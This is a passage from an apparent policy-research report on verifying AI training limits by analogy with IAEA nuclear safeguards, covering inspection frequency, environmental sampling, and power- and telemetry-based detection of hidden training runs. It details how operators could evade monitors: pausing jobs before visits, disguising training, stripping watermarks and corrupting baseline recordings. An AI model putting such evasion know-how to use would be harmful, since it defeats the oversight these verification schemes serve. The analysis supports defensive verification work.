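The operator has to weigh the risk that customers notice a run against the risk that inspectors arrive during it. A run that uses the whole site has a good chance of finishing between visits, but the operator cannot serve its customers for 23 days, and they will notice. A run on a tenth of the chips hardly disturbs the business but will almost certainly still be going when inspectors arrive. The inspectorate would have to make about 35 visits a year to have a 95% chance of visiting during the 30-day run.

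Nuclear inspectors come far less often than that on average. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024 at over 1,300 locations, or between two and three per location. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a total of nearly 3,000 in 191 states for 2025. Both totals combine routine inspections with other visits and don't list complementary accesses separately. At the 2024 average, the chance that a visit would fall within a 30-day run would be less than one in five. However, the IAEA goes much more often to plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

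Arms control treaties have allowed even fewer visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests New START as a precedent. That treaty between the United States and Russia, now expired, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. If inspectors made 18 visits a year at random across a country with twenty campuses like the imagined one, the chance of a visit coinciding with a 30-day run at a particular campus would be about 7%.

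### Why the operator can simply pause

Those percentages are for a run that is still going when the inspectors arrive. A day's warning does limited damage to a nuclear inspection because uranium processing leaves particles that are very hard to clean up in 24 hours, but an operator can stop a computing job in seconds.

Companies that train large models regularly save a copy of the unfinished model so that they don't lose weeks of computing to a hardware failure. An operator who receives notice could continue the undeclared run until the inspectors reach the gate, then stop it, load the software that serves customers, and resume from the last saved copy after the inspectors leave. With 24 visits a year, the operator should expect about two during a 30-day run. If each visit interrupts the run for a day, the run takes 32 days.

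Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two would barely help, and even surprise visits could miss a training run if inspectors may come only during regular working hours. If those hours are 40 of the 168 in a week, the operator could train at night and on weekends and give the chips back to its customers during the day. It would lose 24% of the time, so a 30-day run would take about 39 days, and no inspector would be in the building while it was going on. Data centers run all night, so an AI agreement has little reason to restrict inspections to working hours.

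Giving the state a chance to explain causes a similar problem. Under the Protocol, the agency normally asks its question before requesting access, but it can skip the question if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. For a computing job a delay almost always would, so drafters would have to make skipping the question the default. The agency must also give its reasons for requesting access, which shows the operator which hall has attracted attention.

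Short notice makes it much harder for an operator to hide chips but does almost nothing to stop it from hiding a computing job. Suppose the operator wants to remove 8,000 undeclared chips, eight to a server, before the inspectors arrive, and two technicians need an hour to disconnect and take away each server. The removal takes 2,000 person-hours. With 24 hours' notice the operator would need more than 80 people working without a break, and with two hours' notice it would need 1,000.

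### Records that begin before the notice

The obvious remedy is to record activity between visits. Nuclear inspectors already depend on this. An intact seal, for example, gives them evidence about the whole period since the last visit. According to Xinhua, the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025, about eight for every field verification, and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras.

A log of chip activity would improve the odds in the same way. If the log keeps 90 days of entries, a visit can reveal at least part of a 30-day run if it takes place during the run or in the 90 days after it. By the formula above, four random visits a year would then have about an 80% chance of revealing the run, compared with 29% without the log. If the log goes back a full year, one annual visit would cover every run, and pausing would not help the operator because the log would still show its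 earlier computing.

Wasil and colleagues list what inspectors should examine at a data center, including chip identifiers, activity logs, records of large training runs and signs of tampering. They add that inspections will probably need chips that keep some form of activity log to detect unauthorised training. They also consider continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are always present, as an earlier American-Russian treaty provided for at certain facilities. This would remove the problem of notice, but inspectors still could not tell by looking at the racks what they were computing.

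The log is reliable only if it is protected from tampering. Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs and concealed hardware as the ways to evade this kind of inspection. Seals, which the Protocol already lets inspectors apply at nuclear sites, would help. Inspectors could seal a recording device or power meter on one visit and check on the next whether anyone had opened it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar sequence for national regulation. Auditors would first receive continuous, anonymised reports on how the largest data centers use their chips. Inspectors might come later to look for tampering, and their findings should match the reports. He also mentions an unannounced test in which the auditor sends a calculation to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported run. The test would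 work well for chips the operator has declared idle. At the imagined site, chips serving customers would also answer late, so most alarms would be false.

### Whether access can replace technology

Many proposals for checking AI agreements rely on equipment that does not exist yet, or that nobody has shown to withstand a determined government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, "can often substitute" for such equipment. This matters because governments could send inspectors long before they could replace the world's AI chips.

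The claim is most convincing for locating chips. The technical solution is a chip that reports its own location, for example by how quickly it answers servers in different parts of the world. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors can do much of this now by visiting the data centers, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure that none leave. The operator has to accept foreigners and cameras on its premises, whereas the chip might reveal only its general area.

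Access is a weaker substitute when inspectors need to know what the chips have computed. Scher and Thiergart also propose counting chip-hours, using a register of chip activity that the operator keeps and the inspectorate verifies. One way to verify the register is to repeat part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. They say such a facility would be difficult to set up, and more frequent visits to the operator's own data center would not provide one. They also say that most of the methods they survey would need years of research before anyone could use them.

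Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion expands on the fixed sets of chips that Baker and colleagues mention. Chips that serve customers could work in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside, enough for a chatbot's text but not for the traffic of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access and monitoring, and that inspectors would not need to see any of the operator's code.

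At the imagined site, a single group of 128 chips working at half speed would take about 50 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. To complete an undeclared run of that size in 30 days, the operator would have to install new cables and switches to join about 600 groups, then remove them before a visit. This would take longer than the few minutes needed to pause a job, and cameras might record the work. If 90,000 of the chips were confined to separate groups of 128, only the remaining 10,000 could take part in a large run. Inspectors could then concentrate their logs, seals and interviews on that part of the site.

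But the limit on links must keep working as training methods improve. Researchers are finding ways to train a model across distant groups of chips with less frequent communication between them, and Scher and Thiergart count this among the main difficulties for verification. They warn that even fairly small data centers may need to be monitored, since sites with about 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run.

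## Environmental sampling and its possible counterparts

Environmental sampling lets inspectors detect past work at a uranium plant from the dust it left behind, even after the plant shuts down. A paused training run leaves nothing to see in the data halls, so a data-center inspectorate would want a comparable way to detect past activity.

### How a swipe sample works

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for most power reactors and around 90% for weapons. Centrifuge plants enrich uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. When a little escapes at a pipe joint, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on floors, machines and clothes.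 At a reprocessing plant, the escaping dust also contains plutonium.

Environmental sampling relies on the premise that every nuclear process releases a little of its material, however well the plant contains it, according to *Environmental Sampling Information*, a note by IAEA staff members Kuhn and Fischer. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* reports that samples from around Iraq's destroyed nuclear facilities confirmed this after the Gulf War. The IAEA began routine collection in 1996 and had taken swipe samples at 81 facilities by the end of 1999 to learn what the dust at each one normally contains.

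*Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, written by Wagman for the IAEA, describes how inspectors take samples with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square. They first swipe their own clothing, in case they have brought particles with them. They work in pairs, one handling the cloth and the other the rest of the equipment. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria replaces the labels with codes, screens the samples for radioactivity and sends them to at least two laboratories for detailed analysis. The network includes laboratories in Russia and the United States, and the IAEA mixes in control samples to check the laboratories' accuracy.

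The laboratories use two methods. Bulk analysis dissolves the whole cloth and measures the average composition, which takes three to four weeks. Particle analysis picks out single grains and measures the isotopes in each, usually within a few days. Even a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across contains several billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure.

Suppose a cloth holds one grain of 60% enriched uranium among 10,000 equally large grains of natural uranium. The uranium on the cloth averages 0.717% uranium-235, compared with 0.711% for natural uranium, and an analyst could easily overlook the difference. Measuring each grain separately makes the enriched one obvious.

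Plutonium also carries a date. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and chemical purification removes the americium. If t is the number of years since the last purification, the ratio of americium atoms to remaining plutonium-241 atoms is roughly:

ratio = 2^(t/14) − 1

The ratio is 0.41 after seven years and 1 after fourteen.

### Kalaye Electric, 2003

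In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz and that a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts. It denied that anyone there or anywhere else in the country had tested centrifuges with nuclear material.

According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iranian officials kept inspectors out of one building in March, saying that it was a storeroom and that the officials had no keys. In July Iran refused a request to take samples. It allowed sampling in August, but by then it had rebuilt much of the premises, saying that it was converting a storeroom into a laboratory. The IAEA's August report warned that the work might affect the accuracy of the samples.

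On 16 September, about five weeks after taking the swipes, the agency told Iran that the surviving dust contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in its declared inventory. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride between 1999 and 2002. The tests also explained why 1.9 kg of the gas was missing from two imported cylinders, a loss that Iran had blamed on leaking valves.

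Iran faced other pressure besides the swipes. The IAEA's centrifuge specialists had already judged that Iran could not have reached the technical level at Natanz without testing machines on the gas, and the agency's board had given it until the end of October to cooperate. But the particles were physical evidence against Iran's flat denial.

The source of the particles was harder to settle. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% in centrifuges and that the other particles had arrived on parts it had bought abroad. In May 2005 another country gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to test. By August the results tended to support Iran's account for most of the highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). Nuclear Engineering International, citing the Washington Post, identified the country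 as Pakistan and described the results for low-enriched uranium as less clear.

The most alarming particles were therefore probably unrelated to the tests Iran was hiding. They led inspectors to a real omission, but they were not proof that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium in the workshop.

### Dair Alzour, 2008

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors visited on 23 June 2008, about nine months after the attack, and their samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria had declared no material of that type.

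Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. Some munitions do contain uranium, usually depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) gave this explanation a low probability, because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with such weapons. Israel denied being the source but gave the agency no details of the munitions it had used.

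By August 2009, Syria was also arguing that the particles could not have come from the building because it was still under construction when it was bombed (IAEA, 2009). Syria said it had disposed of the debris that the agency wanted to sample.

The dispute lasted 18 years. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had been a secret reactor resembling one in North Korea, according to the Austrian news report *IAEA stellt 73 Tonnen Uran aus Assad-Ära in Syrien sicher* (News.at). Syria's government obstructed further work on the ground until rebels overthrew it in late 2024, though earlier that year it let inspectors sample three places they suspected of links to the reactor. SpaceWar reported in 2025 that one of the three also had particles of processed natural uranium.

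In July 2026 Syria's new government declared a site that its predecessor had hidden. Inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium there, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026). On 28 August a team at Dair Alzour saw the remains of a cooling system suitable for a reactor, and the IAEA closed its inquiry, according to Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026).

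IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that the reactor had lacked only its fuel. Syria was therefore right that the building was unfinished, but its conclusion does not follow. People or equipment from the place where Syria made the fuel could have carried particles to the reactor before anyone loaded the fuel. The agency now has the uranium metal and could test that explanation by comparing the metal with the 2008 particles.

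### Four properties of the method

Iran and Syria both lost control of evidence that they would have preferred not to leave. Four properties of the dust account for this.

The activity physically produces the trace, so the tests at Kalaye Electric left a record that nobody there chose to create or could have prevented.

The trace is hard to clean away. Particles remained after Iran rebuilt its workshop and after Syria cleared its site. These cases cannot show how often cleaning fails, because a perfect cleanup would not appear in an IAEA report.

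Traces of nuclear material point to a specific activity. Isotopes show the uranium's level of enrichment, and the age of plutonium shows when it was last purified. In September 2004 the IAEA sampled plutonium solutions that appeared to be younger than the 12 to 16 years Iran had stated. Iran then said it had purified one in 1995 and the other in 1998. Dust is less reliable evidence of where the activity took place, because equipment can carry it between sites.

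Wiping a surface for traces of nuclear material reveals little else about a plant, because the cloth picks up no drawings, customer lists or software. A state with nuclear weapons might still regard the exact composition of its plutonium as secret, but sampling exposes no secrets at most plants.

### What a training run leaves on the site and in people's memories

Nobody has an equivalent of the swipe sample for computing, and sampling is not among the three tools that Krawec works through in detail.

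The most obvious candidate is the traces that a training run leaves on ordinary computers, such as job records, fragments of training data and old copies of the unfinished model. Suppose the operator of the imagined site trains a model with a trillion weights. For each weight, common training software also stores two numbers used to calculate the next adjustment. At four bytes per number, one saved copy takes up 12 terabytes, and hourly copies over 30 days add up to about 8,600 terabytes. Many storage drives keep a running total of the data written to them, and deleting files does not reset it. But spread over the site's 12,500 eight-chip servers, the copies come to only about 0.7 terabytes per server. Customers' work could easily account for that much, and the operator could also replace the drives.

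The files are even easier to remove. An operator can make an encrypted drive unreadable within seconds by destroying its key. Job records exist only because someone set the software to keep them, and the same person can change the setting. Genuine records would reveal a lot about the run, but they would also expose the operator's customers and research projects to inspectors.

**Saved weights.** Weights resemble uranium dust in that training always produces them, but the operator decides where they go. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, the operator can send a finished model's two-terabyte file out of the building in about 27 minutes and then delete the original. If inspectors did find a weights file, it would show that a model exists, but not that anyone had trained it there, because companies also download or buy models. Nor does the number of weights determine how many FLOP the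 training used. The file is also likely to be the operator's most valuable secret.

People remember what they did after the files are gone, and the IAEA used this in Iran. Iran had no detailed technical reports or material accounts for the Kalaye tests, but in the autumn of 2003 inspectors met the man who had run the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001, and he produced his personal notebooks. An engineer who kept 77,000 chips working on one job for a month could give the dates, the halls and perhaps the purpose of the run.

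A witness, unlike a dust sample, has to agree to talk, and the state can decide whom inspectors meet. In August 2005, inspectors asked Iran to let them meet the former and current heads of a uranium mining project, but met only the current one. Witnesses can also be mistaken or hold a grudge. Limiting questions to dates and numbers of chips protects secrets better than copying the site's files, though a frightened employee may still reveal more than was asked.

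### Marks inside a finished model

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit its data, so the weights hold traces of that data. Researchers have tried to detect these traces by checking whether a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a test has no known false-alarm rate, because calculating one would require knowing how well the same model would have predicted the text if it had never seen it. One remedy is to put a random mark in the data before training, so that the tester can calculate how often a model would match the mark by chance.

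Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) did this with pictures in *Radioactive data*. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, say 512 of them, and stores a list of the same length for each category, such as "dog". It assigns the picture to the category whose list lines up best with the picture's. The researchers picked a random direction for each category and altered the pixels of some of its pictures, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the pictures' lists shifted in that direction. A model trained on those pictures ends up with category lists that tilt in the same directions.

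The tester matches up the two models' internal coordinates, then measures the cosine of the angle between the secret direction and the category's list. In a model that never saw the marked pictures, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512, or 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would arise by chance about three times in a million. The researchers detected the mark when only 1% of the training pictures were marked, and the probability of a chance match was below one in 10,000. Atli Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, found this version of the test less effective on data with few categories or few pictures in each.

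For text, the mark comes from a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model puts into its own writing. In a common scheme, a secret key sorts the possible next words into "green" and "red" at every step, and the model leans toward green ones. If half the words are green and a text has T words, of which G are green, the score is:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

An unmarked text of 200 words should have about 100 green words. A text with 140 scores 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts.

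Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a model trained on watermarked text from another model picks up a faint preference for green words. They studied fine-tuning, a short round of extra training of an existing model. With access to the weights, they could detect the preference when 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, with less than a one in 100,000 probability of a chance match. Confirming a faint preference can take a lot of text. If the second model chose green words 50.5% of the time, a tester would need about 180,000 words of its output to reach the same confidence.

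Later work has extended the method and shown how to defeat it. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander and colleagues (2025) put watermarked exam questions into the training data of models they trained from scratch. When the questions raised a model's score on a science test by 5%, a match that strong would occur by chance about one time in 1,000. Each model had a billion weights and trained on ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training each one took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the imagined site performs in just over a second.

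Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, examined how someone could hide the copying. They removed the inherited watermark either by rewording the training text in a targeted way or by correcting the model's choice of words as it answered. The second method took little computing and preserved what the model had learned.

An inspectorate could try to use such marks to date a model's training data. It would publish watermarked text with a new key every month, and a model that carried the June mark must have trained on data from June or later. This would take a great deal of text. If marked text had to make up 1% of a training set of ten trillion words, the inspectorate would have to write 100 billion words and persuade developers to collect them. An operator could also evade the method by leaving recent web pages out of its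 training data.

Watermark tests would also lead to false accusations. People post chatbot output on the web, and a developer who collects web pages may train on watermarked text without knowing it. The mark in the model would be real, as the highly enriched particles at Kalaye were, but the developer would not have copied the chatbot on purpose.

### Which candidate comes closest

| Trace | Left by the activity itself | Hard to remove | Points to a specific activity | Reveals little else |
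|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swipe sample | Yes | Mostly | Yes, though not always to the place | Mostly |
| Files and system logs | Only if the software keeps them | No | Yes, if genuine | No |
| Saved weights | Yes | No | Partly: a model exists, but not where anyone trained it | No |
| Staff testimony | No: someone has to talk | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Marks inside a model | Yes, if someone marked the data first | Partly: rewording can remove them | Partly: the data, but not the FLOP or the site | Yes, if the model's outputs are enough |

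Training on marked text can leave traces in a model, and these are the closest counterpart to uranium dust. They form without the operator's cooperation, and a tester may be able to detect them from the model's answers alone. However, they don't reveal the size or location of the training run, which are what the reference rule covers. The run may have used 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁷.

A mark inside a model is hard for inspectors to reach when the operator is hiding that model. At Kalaye, by contrast, inspectors found particles on the workshop's surfaces without Iran handing over any uranium. A test for the mark could work on a model that the operator sells to the public. For an undeclared run whose weights never leave the company, an employee willing to talk would be far more useful, though testimony is less dependable than particles.

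Power draw resembles the dust collected in environmental sampling in that it is hard to avoid, since chips cannot compute without power. But it leaves no record unless someone measures it at the time.

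## Detecting training from power and current

Article 6 of the model Protocol lets inspectors use radiation detectors on short-notice visits. Uranium-235 and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so an inspector with a suitable detector can often identify the material in a container without opening it. The nearest equivalent for a data center is a meter on the electricity supply. It measures a physical effect of the computing inside, and inspectors can read it without seeing the operator's code or customer files.

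Inspectors can use a radiation detector on the day of a visit, but they would have to leave a power meter in place because they cannot measure a job's power draw after it finishes. The meter's record would also cover the days between visits.

### Why a large training run pulses

In each step of training, every chip works through its own share of the data, and then the chips exchange results so that they all adjust the weights in the same way. They draw more power while computing than while communicating. Large runs are usually synchronous, so no chip starts the next step until the slowest one has finished, and the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle and the chips' draw falls by about 30% during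 the exchange.

At the imagined site, a run that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days uses about 77,000 chips. At 700 watts each they draw 54 megawatts, so the site's load would fall and rise by about 16 megawatts every second. Grid operators already treat swings like this as an engineering problem.

Unlike training, inference should produce an uneven combined power draw with no steady rhythm. Requests arrive at different times, each server keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones, and the servers do not wait for one another. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about training, because Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of inference power against measurements. They also note that some permitted inference may be rhythmic, such as running a large batch of documents through a model.

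A single chip shows further signs of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much computing as running the model forward. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as reading it. Each training step also ends with a weight update, during which the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less power.

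### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a large data-center model. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

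They used the readings to fit a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a chip is training. The forest correctly classified 98.2% of half-minute windows from runs it had not been fitted to. It recognised 98.9% of the windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When fitted to eight of the nine chip models, it was at least 99% accurate on ordinary work on the one left out. Forests fitted to a single consumer chip did much worse on data-center chips.

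The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they devised disguises and then refitted the detector to recognise them. The detector was right about 95% of the time on average against kinds of disguise it had no examples of. It was right 43 to 87% of the time against the hardest kinds, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of how it worked. Once it had examples of these, it recognised all of them.

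The low detection rates come from single chips. These matter little under the reference rule, because one chip running at half speed would need more than 6,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. When disguised jobs were spread over several chips, the detector recognised at least 99.6% of the training. The largest machines in these tests had eight chips.

The method's weakness is that the readings reach the inspector through software on the operator's machines, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-proof sensors, signed transmission and protected monitoring software, which chips do not yet provide in the required form. The method is closer to practical use for a cloud company that wants to know whether its customers are training, because the company controls the machines and the customers do not.

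### A probe on one chip's cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a loop that detects changes in current from the magnetic field they produce, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 other computing tasks. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. They took ten million samples a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

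They then recorded 680 runs in four kinds of disguise. When fitted to three of the kinds and tested on the fourth, the detector recognised at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the hardest case it recognised 48 to 88%, compared with 30 to 74% for a detector fitted without any disguised runs. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule designed for that disguise, which raised the rate to at least 98%, but this is weak evidence of how well the detector would recognise a disguise that nobody has tried yet. On the four models for which they report training speed, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

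In the inference examples, the models read text but never generated any, although generating text is a large part of the work a chatbot's chips do. The 97% therefore comes from a mix of work that is easier to classify than a commercial site's.

An outside probe is harder to fool than the chip's own sensors, because the operator has to change the computation itself to change the current. But someone has to install the probe, protect it from tampering and probably remain on site. Researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to reconstruct a model's structure and even its weights, so an operator would have reason to object to a fast probe beside every chip.

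### One meter for the whole site

A slower meter on the site's main supply would reveal much less about any AI model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this option. They represented training with a model of power draw that Ko and Zhu had built to study the stability of the electricity grid, then tested whether a detector could pick out one large run against a background of small training jobs.

The pulse of a real run wanders, because chips overheat, networks clog and the whole run slows to the pace of its slowest part. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a wandering tone. They divide a five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second is in each frame. A computer then finds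 the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

V = (1/36) × (Σ Lⱼ − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|)

Here kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, in steps of 1/16 Hz, and Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at that frequency to the frame's median power. The second sum penalises jumps, so a path that moves between random peaks gets a low score. A steady pulse with ten times the median power would score about 2.3. In one simulated inference record, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

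When the operator did not try to hide, the method flagged at least 96% of the records that contained a large run, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test for a fixed frequency flagged 98% when the pulse was steady but only 23% when it wandered moderately. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that stores one total every 15 minutes would not work.

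In these simulations the large run took 90% of the computing load, which resembles an operator giving nearly the whole site to an undeclared run. A run that used a tenth of the chips for 231 days would be harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated runs that took as little as 20% of the load, and the method flagged them all, but the rest of the load in those simulations was smaller training jobs, not customers' inference.

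A rough calculation suggests the smaller run might still be visible. Ten thousand chips pulsing together by 30% of 700 watts each would move the site's load by 2.1 megawatts. The other 90,000 chips might serve customers in about 700 separate groups of 128, with each group's draw fluctuating by 40% of its peak, as in the simulation. If the groups fluctuate independently, most of the variation would cancel, and the total would fluctuate by only about one megawatt, spread over many frequencies. Nobody has measured whether the groups at a real site are that independent.

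### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to each five-minute record. A day has 288 of them:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 3 false alarms a day

One honest site would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year, roughly a third of the number of field activities the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2024. If the false alarms are independent, only about 6% of days would pass without one.

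Inspectors would therefore judge the day as a whole. On a day of undisguised training, the method would flag about 276 or more of the 288 records, compared with about three at an honest site. If inspectors acted only on days with ten or more flagged records, they would easily catch an operator who made no effort to hide training, and they would act against an honest one by chance less than once in a thousand days.

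Disguise narrows the difference. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds in 46 settings. The method still flagged at least 95% of the records in 43 of the settings, but a variant of one disguise hid 73% of the five-minute records. To find out how long such a run could stay hidden, they added up the evidence over a day. Each record gets a p-value, the approximate share of 5,000 simulated training-free records that scored at least as high. They convert it into a factor:

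e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The test multiplies the factors from successive records and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable record with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.71, which shrinks the product. A record that scores above all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm. In theory, the threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.1% however long the inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated honest days, there were three false alarms.

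With this test, the method caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13%, because the evidence from nearly all of those runs does not build up over time. Another version of the disguise hid 55% of the records, and the test caught every such run within six hours.

Hiding also made training less efficient when Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model, with 30 million weights, on one chip. The disguise that escaped detection in 13% of runs needed 93% more computing to train the model equally well, or 81% more after they tuned both the disguised and the ordinary training. The disguise that the test always detected needed 267% more. It is unknown whether the penalty is as large for a model with a trillion weights. If it were 93%, an undeclared run on the whole imagined site would take about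 45 days instead of 23, and the chance that at least one of twelve random visits a year would fall during the run would rise from 54% to 79%.

False alarms are a bigger problem for detectors that watch individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. If one window in a hundred at a site contained training, only about one alarm in four would be correct. The errors would not be random, because a customer who runs the same regular job every night could set off a false alarm every night.

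### Comparing the work with the declaration

These detectors check whether the work looks like training, so they need examples of training, and preferably of disguised training. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which inspectors record the operator's permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flag anything that departs from the recordings. Inspectors don't have to guess how someone might cheat, and a hidden job has to resemble specific declared work, which is harder than not resembling training.

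Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this comparison on one H200 with a current probe. He recorded 23.4 hours of activity, in which all the AI work used a model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of declared work only and used it to score how unusual each five-second window was. He set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work. An alarm began when three of five successive windows scored above the threshold.

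On a test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, usually within about three seconds, but in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson used the same kind of disguise in all 188 episodes and did not adapt it to the monitor.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated answers for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

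The comparison depends entirely on its recordings, and Kimpson spoiled them on purpose to see what would happen.

| Recordings of declared work | Hidden training on the test day | Alarms on declared work | What the inspector would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours | The monitor works |
| Only answer generation, in both sets | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | Almost constant while the chip was idle | Something is wrong with the recordings |
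| Idle time in the set that fixes the threshold, but missing from the set that defines normal work | All 188 episodes missed | None | Nothing |

In the last row, the monitor had not been trained on idle chips, so it scored idle time as very unusual. The recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, which raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. Training that runs while inspectors make their recordings has the same effect. When it made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised run completely and raised no extra alarms.

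An inspector could test a monitor that has raised no alarms by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would catch the failure in the table, where the monitor flagged 0.17% of known training instead of 100%. It would not catch the subtler corruption, because a monitor that missed the disguised run still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson proposes that inspectors attend the recordings, which must take place when the operator cannot train. They should also spread the recordings over several days. When he used recordings from a single session, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Warhead inspections that compare each weapon with a reference item have the same difficulty, because inspectors must first establish that the reference is a real warhead.

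An alarm from the comparison shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Training and ordinary scientific computing got similar scores, so the size of the score does not show which one the chip ran. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. This approach suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare all its work. But the reference rule requires it to declare only large training runs, so a customer's undeclared weather simulation would set off an alarm without breaking the rule.

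Kimpson also fitted a classifier to examples of training from the same chip, and it too detected all 188 episodes. The two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published did worse in his tests. The one fitted to disguised training detected the hidden runs but also flagged every window in which the chip was only processing prompts. The one fitted only to ordinary workloads raised few such false alarms but missed the best-disguised run entirely. An inspectorate that brought a ready-made classifier to a new site could not know which kind of error to expect.

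### What total electricity use can bound

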